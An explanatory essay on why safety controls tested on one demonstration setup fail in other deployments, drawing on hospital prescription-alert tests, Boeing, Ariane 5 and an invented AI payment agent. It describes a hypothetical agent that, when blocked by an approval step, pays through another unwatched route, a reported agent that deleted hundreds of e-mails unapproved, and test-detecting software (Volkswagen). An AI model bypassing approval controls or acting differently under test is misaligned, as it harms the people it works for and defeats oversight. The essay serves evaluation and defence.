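# Why safety controls verified on a demonstration setup fail in other deployments, and how to test the deployed population

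## What a test on one setup shows

A safety control is a part of a system meant to prevent or stop a harmful outcome. Smoke alarms are safety controls, and so are the pop-ups that warn a doctor about a dangerous dose. In an AI product, the control may be a filter that blocks certain answers, a step at which a person must approve an action, or a refusal that the developer has trained into the model. Makers often test a control on one copy of the system that they configured by hand, then quote the result as a property of the product. Their customers run other copies with other settings, and showing that the control works on those copies takes separate evidence.

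### The basic terms

Suppose a manufacturer mounts a smoke alarm with a fresh battery on the ceiling of a test room, then lights a small fire to see whether the alarm sounds. The test room is the demonstration setup, the single configured copy of a system on which its maker or an evaluator tests the control. The configuration is the settings, versions, connected tools and surroundings the system runs with. For the alarm, it includes the battery's condition, the ceiling height and the number of closed doors between the alarm and the person asleep.

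Each alarm in a real home is a deployment: one copy of the system in real use, with its own configuration, operator and users. In one home it hangs next to the shower. In another, somebody has borrowed the battery for a remote control. (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, use the word for the whole business of adopting AI tools in users' settings; the sense here is narrower, so that one can count deployments.)

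The deployed population is all the deployments that a safety claim covers, so it depends on how the claim is worded. The claim "This alarm wakes people in any home" includes a home where the alarm's battery is missing. Limiting the claim to homes that follow the leaflet excludes that home and makes the claim much easier to support.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical clinical deployments of the same language model. One passes the user's question straight to the model and returns the first response. The other makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. When a user asks about a drug interaction, the first deployment answers the question, while the second gives no recommendation until somebody supplies the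 missing facts. Vishwarupe and colleagues write this as B = f(M, S, C), where deployed behaviour B depends on the model's weights M (the numbers that training produced), the prompts, tools and other software S around the model, and the context C, meaning the users, the task and the human oversight. The safety control in this example is entirely in S, so a test of M alone cannot distinguish the two deployments.

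Customers run AI systems, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes from models. A model is the engine, and an AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, into something people can use.

### Three things that differ from copy to copy

A system prompt is the standing instructions an operator gives a language model before any user writes to it. One company's prompt may require the model to check with a manager before every purchase, and another's may discourage it from interrupting staff at all.

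A scaffold is the software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools or passes outputs between model calls. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) contrasts the scaffolded model with the "bare" one, which responds directly to a prompt.

Quantization rounds a model's weights to fewer bits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. The rounding can change the model's behavior, and a customer who rents the model from a hosting company may not know how much rounding the company applied.

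Two providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance therefore asks evaluators to record which provider served the model and any known details of how it was served.

Sometimes customers cannot obtain the tested configuration at all. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) describes such a case for the language model that Apple ships on its devices. Apple's technical report gives benchmark results for a private version with a task-specific add-on. Pandey and colleagues do not dispute those results, but outside developers can build only on the general model, so they cannot ship the version Apple tested.

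### The running example: a control on payments

The following case and its numbers are invented. A vendor sells an AI office agent, a system that works through tasks on its own by calling tools such as e-mail, a calendar and a bank connection. The agent reads invoices and can pay suppliers. It has a safety control that must stop any payment that no person has approved.

The vendor's engineers installed the agent in their own test office, with the model version, system prompt, scaffold and bank connection they know best. They tried 1,000 times to get an unapproved payment through, and the control stopped every attempt. The vendor now promises on its website that the agent "never pays without approval", but 2,000 companies use the product, each with its own settings.

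Real systems have similar approval steps, and in at least one of them the step is a setting. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a field in the developer's request to the model determines whether a person must approve the model's calls to outside tools. The documentation's example sets this field to "never", which is sensible because the tool is public and read-only, but it recommends approvals when sensitive data is involved. The documentation of Apache ShardingSphere, an open-source database project, adds that these calls need approval by default and that developers should keep approval on for tools that can write data or cause side effects. In a post titled *Response API* on OpenAI's forum, one developer complained that an empty list of exempt tools had turned off all approval requests, though the developer had expected it to exempt none.

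So two companies can buy the same agent, and one of them can be running it without the control.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

"The control works" can mean that it can work, that it works reliably in this setup, or that it works in the deployments people use. Medicine has a similar distinction, which Haynes (1999), in *Can it work?*, credits to the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane. Efficacy is whether a treatment does more good than harm under ideal circumstances, and effectiveness is whether it does so under the usual circumstances of care. For software controls, it helps to split efficacy into the first two meanings above, because a control that has worked once may still be unreliable in the same setup.

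A small amount of careful evidence is enough to show that a control **can work**. The vendor has to show that an unapproved payment was stopped and that the control stopped it, since the payment could have failed for another reason, such as an empty bank account. The natural check is to repeat the attempt with the control switched off and everything else unchanged, and confirm that the payment goes through. Researchers use the term internal validity for confidence that the thing under test caused the difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) states explicitly that internal validity does not justify generalizing to other organizations or other versions of the AI system.

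The claim that the control **works in this setup** is about a rate, so testing it takes many attempts. The attempts should differ in the ways real payments differ, the configuration should stay fixed throughout, and the tester should decide beforehand what counts as a failure. Even then, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a measured harm rate depends on the model, the method of provoking the harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method, and changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same. The vendor's result of 1,000 out of 1,000 is good evidence for this claim if the attempts were varied and someone recorded the configuration.

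The claim that the control **works in the deployments people use** is about a population, here the 2,000 companies. Supporting it requires either results from inside a number of those companies, chosen so that the awkward ones had a fair chance of selection, or a good argument that whatever makes the control work is the same in all of them. This is a question of external validity, which the International Network's guidance defines as whether results obtained under test conditions generalise to real-world conditions. The vendor doesn't yet have the evidence it needs to support the promise on its website.

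A demonstration setup tends to be more favourable to a control than ordinary use is. *Making trials matter*, an article on clinical trials, describes a similar difference in medicine. A trial of efficacy takes place in a well-resourced setting with highly selected participants, and the researchers enforce the treatment strictly and monitor it closely. In normal practice, people apply it flexibly. The vendor's test office resembles an efficacy trial quite closely, since its engineers understand every setting and notice when something looks wrong. The vendor is right to begin with favourable conditions, because a control that fails there needs repair before anyone spends money on testing it elsewhere.

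### Why more trials on the same setup do not help

A vendor who hears this objection may offer to repeat the test with 100,000 attempts. That would make the claim about the vendor's own setup more precise, though 1,000 attempts without a failure already rule out a failure rate above about 0.3% there, at the usual 95% confidence.

Two different possibilities for the 2,000 companies would produce the same test result. In one, the control works in every company. In the other, it works in 1,400 companies and stops nothing in the remaining 600, because those companies send payments through a connection that the control does not cover. The vendor's test office has the same settings in both cases, and the control stops 1,000 of 1,000 attempts there. Kaur measures the weight of a test result by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the risk is high divided by its probability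 if the risk is acceptable. Here the two probabilities are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the result favours neither possibility. Each further attempt multiplies the ratio by 1, so it is still 1 after 100,000 attempts.

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, describes a researcher who wants to know how fast maple leaves decompose on a lake bottom at a depth of one metre. The researcher fills eight small net bags with leaves, leaves them together at one spot, and calculates an average rate after a month. The average is valid for that spot, but it doesn't show how the rate varies along the one-metre depth line, and neither would an average from eighty bags at the same spot. The researcher has sampled a smaller space than the "inference space", the space that the conclusion is about. Hurlbert uses the term "pseudoreplication" for running a statistical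 test as though such bags were independent evidence about the larger space. For a question about the whole line, the sample size is the number of locations, however many bags are at each.

The vendor made all 1,000 attempts on one setup. For a claim about the 2,000 companies, that is a sample of one, and the setup tested does not belong to any of them.

Running more trials at one company removes only part of the error. Suppose a tester picks one company at random, makes n attempts there and uses the success rate as an estimate for all companies. The variance of that estimate, its expected squared error, is D + T/n, where T is the trial-to-trial variation within a company and D is how much the control's true success rate varies between deployments. A larger n shrinks T/n towards zero but does not change D. If the tester picked one of the 600 uncovered companies, the measured rate would be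 either 100% or 0%, depending on the company, and never the true average of 70%, however many payments the tester tried. The vendor is in a weaker position than this tester because nobody chose the test office at random.

AI evaluators face the same problem with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers how to analyse them. NIST's announcement of that work, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a selection of those questions. Testing a single deployment adds another layer of selection, since a model can do well on every question of a given kind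 in one configuration and badly in another.

The extra trials add a little support to the claim about deployments. All 2,000 companies run some of the same code as the test office, and the trials would probably have exposed a fault in that shared code. The clean result therefore makes failures from shared code less likely at every company. But most of that evidence comes from the first few hundred attempts, and none of it covers the parts that companies configure themselves.

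### The order of the evaluator's work

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) proposes that evaluators of deployed AI ask what claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and with what assumptions, instead of what score the system achieved. An evaluator who does this starts by writing down the claim. For the office agent, the claim has to name the harm (a payment leaves the account without a person's approval), the companies it covers, and the success rate that would be good enough.

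Next, the evaluator finds out which deployments exist, which can be hard if the vendor sells through resellers. This produces a sampling frame, the list or procedure from which the evaluator draws the deployments to test. The evaluator then chooses companies from the frame and tests the control inside them, with the prompts, tools and approval settings that each company actually uses. Finally, the evaluator ties the result to application conditions, which are requirements a deployment must meet for the vendor's safety argument to apply to it, such as "every payment tool goes through the approval step". This last step continues after the test because the 2,000 companies will keep changing their settings.

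## Hospital prescription alerts as designed and as installed

American hospitals have already measured the problem that the office-agent vendor has not yet looked at. Their electronic health record software holds each patient's diagnoses, allergies and test results, and it should warn doctors when they enter a dangerous prescription. These warnings are the safety control, and each hospital can set them up in its own way. Since 2008, thousands of hospitals have run a standard test on the systems their own doctors use.

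### The product and its settings

Most hospitals build prescription alerts from two products, a record system and a drug database that contains the rules for when a warning appears. Different companies usually supply the two.

A 2009 federal law distributed more than $30 billion to hospitals, clinics and doctors for adopting record systems, and vendors had to get their systems certified. Approved testing bodies examined each product before hospitals installed it. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) says the programme's evaluations after installation "were never effective". Certification also did not cover each hospital's own settings, because testing every installation separately was impractical.

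A hospital's settings strongly affect which warnings appear. In Medi-Span, the drug database that Co and colleagues studied, the hospital decides how severe an interaction between two drugs must be to trigger a warning, how far a dose may exceed the recommended one, and whether an allergy warning covers only the drug itself or also chemically related drugs. Vendors provide these choices because hospitals insist on them.

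There is good evidence that the control can work. In a Boston hospital study cited in Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), computerized ordering cut medication errors by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days. It was unclear how well these systems worked in the hospitals that bought them.

### How the Leapfrog test works

Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and the University of Utah designed the test, and the Leapfrog Group, which publishes safety ratings of US hospitals, runs it as part of a voluntary yearly survey. The steps below follow Leapfrog's *CPOE (computerized physician order entry) Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025).

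1. The hospital downloads a list of 9 to 13 fictitious patients and has three hours to enter them into its record system, with their ages, weights, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results. It must use the live system or a copy that mirrors it exactly.
2. It then downloads a list of prescriptions for those patients. A new three-hour limit covers everything that remains.
3. A clinician who regularly prescribes for inpatients enters and signs each order, writes down any warning or block, and cancels the order. Pharmacists and computer staff may not do this step. If the hospital shows fewer warnings to some doctors than to others, it has to test the lowest level.
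4. The team copies the results into an online form, and somebody whom the chief executive has designated affirms that they are accurate.
5. The website calculates the score immediately.

One order in the practice version is for 1,000 mg of phenytoin a day, and the system should either warn of an overdose or refuse the dose. Another order combines two common constipation remedies and should trigger no warning. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost all the dangerous orders come from incidents in which real patients were injured or died.

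The test also includes control orders, which should produce no warning, to detect hospitals that report a warning for everything. Leapfrog disqualifies a hospital that reports too many warnings on these orders or runs out of time, which happens to fewer than 1% of hospitals a year.

In the years that Co and colleagues studied, the score was the number of dangerous orders that drew the right warning or block, divided by the number of test orders the hospital could enter. Orders for drugs the hospital does not stock are excluded, but orders that test a type of alert its system lacks count as failures. Each hospital receives a slightly different set of orders of equal difficulty, so that hospitals cannot share answers.

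Leapfrog Group's *2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey* (2026) gives a hospital's system full marks on the test for getting only 60% of the orders right.

### The same database before and after installation

Co and colleagues randomly chose a test that a Medi-Span hospital had taken in 2018 and ran it on Medi-Span with every possible alert switched on. They used a test harness, which feeds orders to the database without going through a record system. The product scored 94%. Hospitals using Medi-Span averaged 65.7% that year, and their scores ranged from 24.2% to 100%.

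The vendor could not use this method to test alerts for laboratory results or alerts for drugs that need monitoring, so the researchers recalculated the hospitals' scores without either type.

| What the alert should catch | Medi-Span, every alert on | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Drug unsafe with the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
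| Two drugs that do the same job | 100% | 75.0% |
| Two drugs that interact | 100% | 78.0% |
| Daily dose too high | 100% | 80.4% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Wrong route into the body | 50% | 95.3% |
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 100% | 96.6% |
| **All of the above** | **94%** | **65.7%** |
| Orders that could kill (also counted above) | 100% | 81.2% |

The largest difference is for age. The age orders all concern older patients, for whom a sedative such as diazepam can be a poor choice. The database had a rule for all of them, but the average hospital's system warned about roughly one in five of these orders.

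In every category, at least one hospital scored 0% and at least one scored 100%. Co and colleagues take the zeros as a sign that some hospitals had switched off a type of alert, or that it was not working as designed. These extremes should be read with some caution because each category contains few orders. In its first years, the test gave each adult hospital 50 orders (Leapfrog Group, 2010), or about five per category if the length has stayed similar.

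Some of the missing warnings were probably not caused by anyone's choice of settings. A diagnosis alert can fire only if the record contains the diagnosis in a form the software can read. Most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status accurate in the problem list that the alerts depend on, so the rule about drugs that harm a fetus may be switched on and still never fire. The test harness gave the database complete information every time.

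For drug route, the hospitals scored higher than the database, 95.3% against 50%. The test included some unlikely routes that Medi-Span's editors had chosen not to cover, and the vendor is now adding them. Many hospitals also delete dangerous routes from the ordering menu, so that a doctor can order the cancer drug vincristine only into a vein, not into the spinal fluid, where it can kill. The test counts a blocked order as a success even if the drug database does nothing. So a test of one component can underrate the installed system as well as overrate it, and nobody could have predicted from the 94% which categories it would underrate.

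### How little the vendor's name predicts

Testing one installation per vendor is unlikely to be enough, because hospitals' scores depended very little on which vendor's record system they used. Co and colleagues studied 358 Medi-Span hospitals that took the test between 2017 and 2019, using record systems from four vendors. They modelled each hospital's score using its vendor, size, ownership, location, teaching status and membership of a hospital chain. Together, these factors explained 3.7% of the variation in scores. Without the vendor, the figure was 3.6%, so the vendor accounted for about 0.1%.

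Classen and colleagues had found a larger share in a larger sample. Across 2,314 hospitals from 2009 to 2018, the record-system vendor explained 9.9% of the variation, and vendor and hospital characteristics together explained 14.6%. Hospitals using the most common vendor averaged 67.4% over the period, while those using the second most common averaged 54.5%.

The vendor explained 9.9% of the variation in one study and 0.1% in the other. Co and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because years of tuning by vendors and hospitals have made the products more alike. The samples also differ. About 77% of the Medi-Span hospitals used the same vendor's record system, which limits how much of the variation vendors could explain, and all of them used one drug database. The older sample mixed databases, so some differences between databases may have been counted as differences between vendors. In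 both studies, at least 90% of the variation remains after accounting for the vendor.

*Ensuring Safe Performance of Electronic Health Records* (Bates, Newark and colleagues, 2019) compared hospitals that had the same record system and drug database. It covered the four most common pairings in the 2018 results, each with more than 200 hospitals. Within each pairing, the best and worst hospitals were 65 to 86 percentage points apart.

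Chance explains part of this spread, since a hospital may draw orders that happen to suit its settings. If about 40 orders counted towards each score in the Medi-Span study, chance would give the scores a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of at most about 7.5 points. The actual standard deviation among hospitals with the most common record system was 14.5 points. Comparing the squares of these figures (the variances) shows that chance accounts for at most roughly a quarter of the variance, and the rest reflects real differences between hospitals.

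Co and colleagues attribute those differences mainly to how hospitals implement and configure the software. That is the most likely explanation, but they reached it partly by ruling out others. Their data included test scores and hospital characteristics, but not which alerts each hospital had switched on.

### Why hospitals switch warnings off

A hospital may have a good reason to disable alerts. Too many warnings take up so much time and attention that doctors start dismissing the important ones along with the trivial ones, a problem known as alert fatigue.

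Doctors override between 49% and 96% of the alerts they see, according to a 2006 systematic review cited in *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information*. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* lists three later studies that found override rates of 53.6%, 87.6% and 93%. Some hospitals therefore trim the alerts before doctors see them. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) describes how Erlangen University Hospital in Germany reviewed and reconfigured its alert software before switching it on.

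The 94% therefore comes from a configuration that few hospitals would want to run. The scoring rule also favoured systems that warned too often. The test in those years included "nuisance" orders, harmless combinations that should not trigger a warning, but Bates and colleagues confirm that these did not count towards the overall score, so a product with every alert switched on would lose no points for warning about them.

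Hospitals could gain in the same way. *The tradeoffs between safety and alert fatigue* (Co, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,599 hospitals that took the test in both 2017 and 2018. Those that warned on at least one nuisance order scored about 3 points higher overall. Leapfrog has since changed the rule so that a category called "Excessive Alerts" counts towards the overall score.

But alert fatigue does not justify the whole gap. Hospitals that trimmed their alerts carefully would drop the trivial warnings and keep those about deadly orders. In 2018, according to Bates and colleagues, hospitals correctly gave no warning on 89.7% of nuisance orders but warned on only 83% of potentially fatal ones.

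AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarizes a study of one institution where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years. Nearly all the overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, while most overrides of alerts about age or kidney function were not. In the Medi-Span table, the average hospital warned on 96.6% of allergy orders and 22% of age orders, so it had kept the warnings that doctors could often safely dismiss and lacked most of those they needed. The institution in the override study used an older system it had built itself, and the pattern may differ elsewhere.

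In a Leapfrog score, a warning counts as a success if it appears, even if doctors at that hospital would click past it. Given the override rates, the share of dangerous orders that the warnings prevent is probably lower than the score.

Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) recommends a "hard stop", which blocks the order outright, for the few prescriptions that are never acceptable. A hospital that uses hard stops for those and drops the trivial warnings can have fewer pop-ups and safer prescribing than it would with the factory settings.

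### How far to trust the gap

The difference of about 28 points between 94% and 65.7% has errors in both directions. The hospitals volunteered, and Classen and colleagues expect that hospitals outside the survey would do worse. Each hospital also tested itself and entered its own answers. Both facts suggest that the true hospital average is lower than the reported one.

The gap is probably also wider because the database was tested outside any record system, with perfect data, and on only one version of the test, while the hospitals took many versions. Still, some hospitals scored 100% with the same database installed in a live system.

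Two of the five authors, Howard Strasberg and Bruce Hanway, work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells Medi-Span. A finding that hospitals' configuration matters more than their choice of record system suits a company that sells neither. Still, the paper reports the product's 50% score on drug route, and Bates and colleagues found equally wide spreads in a publicly funded study with no authors from the vendor. A remaining weakness is that people who helped develop the test also wrote most of the research on it.

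Co and colleagues cite a study in which each 5% increase in score went with a 43% lower rate of preventable harm from drugs (95% confidence interval 12% to 63%). Classen and colleagues give the same result as four fewer cases per 100 admissions. The study covered 1,000 admissions at only five hospitals.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is hard to believe over a wide range. If the 43% reduction applied to every 5-point step, moving a hospital from 65.7% to 94% would eliminate about 96% of preventable drug harm. Hospitals with better alerts probably do other things better too, and a comparison of five hospitals cannot separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of those other things.

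### Newer results

Hospitals' scores have risen since 2018. The Medi-Span hospitals averaged 68.8% in 2019, and Co and colleagues put recent scores across all hospitals at about 75%. The gap between hospitals and the factory product has probably narrowed, but subtracting 75 from 94 does not give its present size, because Co and colleagues ran the factory product only on the 2018 version of the test. Leapfrog has since dropped the allergy orders, on which nearly every hospital did well.

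News reports give higher figures, but these are the share of hospitals that met Leapfrog's standard, not the share of dangerous orders that hospitals now catch. TechTarget reports that 66% of hospitals met the standard in 2018 and 90% did by 2025. A hospital can meet it with a score of only 60% on the test if it enters at least 85% of inpatient drug orders by computer.

Scores still vary widely between hospitals. Co and colleagues give preliminary results from the 2024 test for two hospital chains, each of which used one record system and one drug database throughout. Scores ranged from 69% to 93% in the chain of 17 hospitals, and from 26% to 89% in the chain of 16. Co and colleagues expect even more variation from AI tools that advise on prescriptions, because differences in local data, as well as in settings, will affect those tools.

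Leapfrog's instructions require each hospital to take its own test, even if all the hospitals in its chain use the same ordering system.

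## How a working control fails in another setup

The hospital researchers could count the missing warnings but could not see which settings had removed them. Accident investigators can usually learn more, because they can read the software, the test records and sometimes the e-mails. Their reports and some recent AI cases show six ways a control that works on the demonstration setup can fail elsewhere. Several of these can occur in one deployment, and some faults appear only when two particular settings are combined.

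### The control is missing, off or tied to an option

A company can buy the office agent and set approvals to "never", just as a hospital can switch off a type of alert. The problem is harder to notice when every customer has the control but it works only alongside an optional extra. Boeing sold about 200 aircraft with a warning that depended on an extra in this way.

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wings lose lift. The Boeing 737 MAX has a sensor for it on each side of the cockpit. Because these sensors sometimes fail, a "disagree" alert should appear on the pilots' display when the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. This alert was standard equipment. Airlines could also pay for a dial that showed the angle itself.

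*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) traces how the alert came to depend on the dial. In 2014 the software supplier, Rockwell Collins, asked Boeing whether the two should be linked. Boeing eventually said no, and the versions Collins delivered in early 2015 kept them separate. Boeing then reported that the alert could appear when pilots were already seeing a message that a sensor had no valid data. Collins fixed this separate fault in July 2015 by making the software show the alert only if the dial was on display. As a result, the alert could never appear on an aircraft without the dial. Boeing retested the reported fault, found it gone and accepted the software.

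Fewer than 20% of MAXs had the dial. Boeing had delivered about 250 aircraft by November 2018, so roughly 200 were flying without a working alert. These included the ones flown by Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines. Each airline lost a MAX in a crash, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

In both crashes, a system called MCAS pushed the nose down after a sensor gave false readings, so the missing alert did not bring the aircraft down by itself. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, maintain that the alert was not critical to safety. But Indonesian investigators concluded that its absence left the Lion Air crew less aware of what was happening. A working alert might also have led mechanics to the faulty sensor before the fatal flight.

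The only outward sign of this fault is that the alert stays silent, which a working alert also does when the sensors agree. Boeing could have found the fault in July 2015 by feeding two readings 15 degrees apart to the display on an aircraft without the dial. Engineers repeat old tests after a change to check that everything else still works, which is called regression testing. Here, those tests had to include the configuration that four out of five aircraft had. Boeing discovered the problem during routine tests in August 2017, three months after airlines began carrying passengers on the MAX.

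### The new surroundings break an assumption

A control that is switched on and unchanged can still fail because something around it is different. On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course on its first flight and broke up about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996) traced the accident to guidance software that engineers had kept from the Ariane 4.

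The rocket carried two identical guidance units that measured its movements. The safety control was a backup system in which a unit that detected an error shut itself down and the main computer switched to the other one.

Part of the software aligned the guidance unit before launch and then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 4 needed this in case the countdown paused late, but Ariane 5 did not. Ariane 5 also built up horizontal speed five times faster. A number calculated from that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value that the software's 16-bit format could hold. The error shut down the back-up unit, and the active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

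The engineers had known that seven variables could cause such an error. They protected four and left three unprotected because they judged that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For this variable, that judgement was correct on Ariane 4. The back-up arrangement depended on another assumption, that equipment fails at random and one unit at a time, but a second unit running the same software gives no protection against a mistake in that software.

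The Inquiry Board describes a ground test that would have exposed the fault, in which engineers would put the guidance unit on a turntable and feed it the acceleration signals expected on an Ariane 5 flight. Nobody ran this test, because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. Simulations of the whole flight used software in place of the real guidance units, partly because engineers considered them already fully qualified. After the accident, simulations with the real software and the real trajectory reproduced the failure.

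A similar failure seems to have occurred in February 2026. Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest e-mails to delete and to do nothing until she agreed. That instruction had worked on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger "compaction", in which an agent replaces earlier parts of its working record with a shorter summary. The instruction was lost during compaction, according to a post by Yue quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), records that the agent deleted hundreds of e-mails and that Yue could not stop it remotely.

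That explanation may be incomplete. Yue had earlier removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as unsure whether she had missed one. Either way, a trial on a full-size copy of the real inbox would probably have exposed the problem. A big advantage of testing in real surroundings is that the tester does not have to guess which assumption will fail.

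### Operators loosen it

A control that is strict when installed can be much weaker a year later. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks the user to approve each action by default. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. That share rises as users gain experience, according to Anthropic's own study, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

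Anthropic attributes the rise partly to growing trust and partly to users configuring the product to suit their preferences. Either can be reasonable, since someone who has watched an agent for months knows a good deal about how it behaves. But a safety test on the default settings reflects new users' setups better than experienced users' setups. Experienced users may also be giving the agent more ambitious tasks.

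False alarms are another reason to loosen a control. Evolv sells AI weapons scanners to schools. In a complaint against the company, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that in October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which somebody then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity afterwards, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. That many false alarms can cause the same alert fatigue as in hospitals, and staff may turn the sensitivity back down.

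Because one setting affects both rates, the evaluator has to measure missed weapons and false alarms at the same setting, the one staff use on an ordinary day. If a seller takes the detection rate from a strict setting and the false alarm rate from a lenient one, no school could get both rates at once. A changed default and approvals that arrive faster than anyone could read the request are useful signs that an approval step has loosened. The evaluator should check again some months after installation, since a test in the first week will miss most of the drift.

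### The action takes a route the control does not watch

In the running example, the payment agent's approval step can work every time it runs and still fail to stop unapproved payments. The step is built into one tool, the vendor's bank connection. When the agent calls that tool, the software holds the payment, shows a person the payee and the amount, and releases the money only after the person approves. The vendor's test office has no other way to pay anyone, so all 1,000 attempts had to go through the approval step.

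Suppose one customer, a building firm, has also connected its accounting package to the agent. The package has its own login at the bank and can send payments in batches. In March the agent pays 400 invoices, 310 through the bank tool and 90 through the accounting package.

The approval log lists 310 payments, all approved. The bank statement lists 400 payments, and nobody approved the other 90, or 22.5% of the total. A manager who checks only the log will miss them, because the log contains only payments that went through the control.

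The firm probably has other routes around the approval. The agent could e-mail the bookkeeper a request to pay a supplier today, and the bookkeeper might assume somebody had already approved it. If the approval covers only an invoice number, the agent could change the supplier's bank details afterwards. It could also set up a monthly payment that needs approval only once.

The agent doesn't have to be devious for this to happen. Suppose it is instructed to pay an invoice by Friday, and the bank tool returns a message that the payment is waiting for approval. An obvious next step for a system built to finish tasks is to try paying through the accounting package.

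A tester who begins with the approval step will tend to test only the approval step. It works better to begin with the harm, money leaving the account, and work backwards:

1. List every tool, login and person through which money can leave the firm.
2. Try to send a small unapproved payment through each of them, to an account that the tester controls.
3. Compare a month of bank statements with the approval records, line by line.

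The comparison in step 3 matters most, because it can reveal routes that nobody thought to list. If it does, the firm can ask its bank to require a person's approval for every outgoing payment, whichever program sends it. This covers all the routes, but a person who has to approve 90 payments in one batch may not read them all.

### The maker picked or tuned the demonstration

Suppose the vendor sets up the agent in 20 different ways, tests the control in each and shows customers the best result. Suppose also that success rates across possible setups roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected result of the best setup is then

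expected best = average + standard deviation × E(n),

where E(n) is the expected largest value among n random draws from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. For 20 draws, E(n) is about 1.87, so the expected best is 70 + 10 × 1.87 = 88.7, or about 89%.

| Setups tried | E(n) | Expected best result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 82% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 85% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 89% |

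You can check the last row with a short calculation. The chance that all 20 setups fall below some level is the chance that one does, raised to the 20th power. This equals one half when each setup has a 96.6% chance of falling below the level. On this bell curve, that level is about 88%. The average is slightly higher than this halfway point because an occasional very good setup raises it.

Only about 3% of setups reach the demonstration's 89%. If the 2,000 companies had the same spread, about 60 would do as well as the demonstration and half would be below 70%.

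Retesting the winning setup with new attempts will not always reveal the problem. If the differences between the 20 setups' results are all real, the winner should score about 89% again. If the setups are equally good and their results differed only by luck, because the vendor made few attempts on each, the winner should score about 70%. If half of the variance between the results is real, the winner should keep half of its lead and score about 79%. A repeat test can therefore remove the luck, but the evaluator has to test other deployments to find out whether the vendor chose an unusually favourable setup.

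Tuning has much the same effect. An engineer who keeps rewriting the system prompt until the control passes the same 50 test cases is trying many setups and keeping the best, even if nobody counts them. This is usually honest work, since a demonstration is supposed to show the product working. The vendor should report how many versions its engineers tried and how all of them scored. For a fair test, the vendor freezes the configuration, the evaluator writes cases the engineers have not seen, and someone outside the company picks the deployments at random.

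### The system behaves differently under test

US regulators measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, running the car on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen used this predictability to cheat. In its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, the company admitted that around 2006 its staff realized they could not build a diesel that both met the coming limit on nitrogen oxides and attracted enough buyers. They instead wrote software that detected the test and kept the emission controls fully working during it. On the road, the software weakened the controls, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

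About 590,000 Volkswagen cars had emissions of up to 40 times the standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

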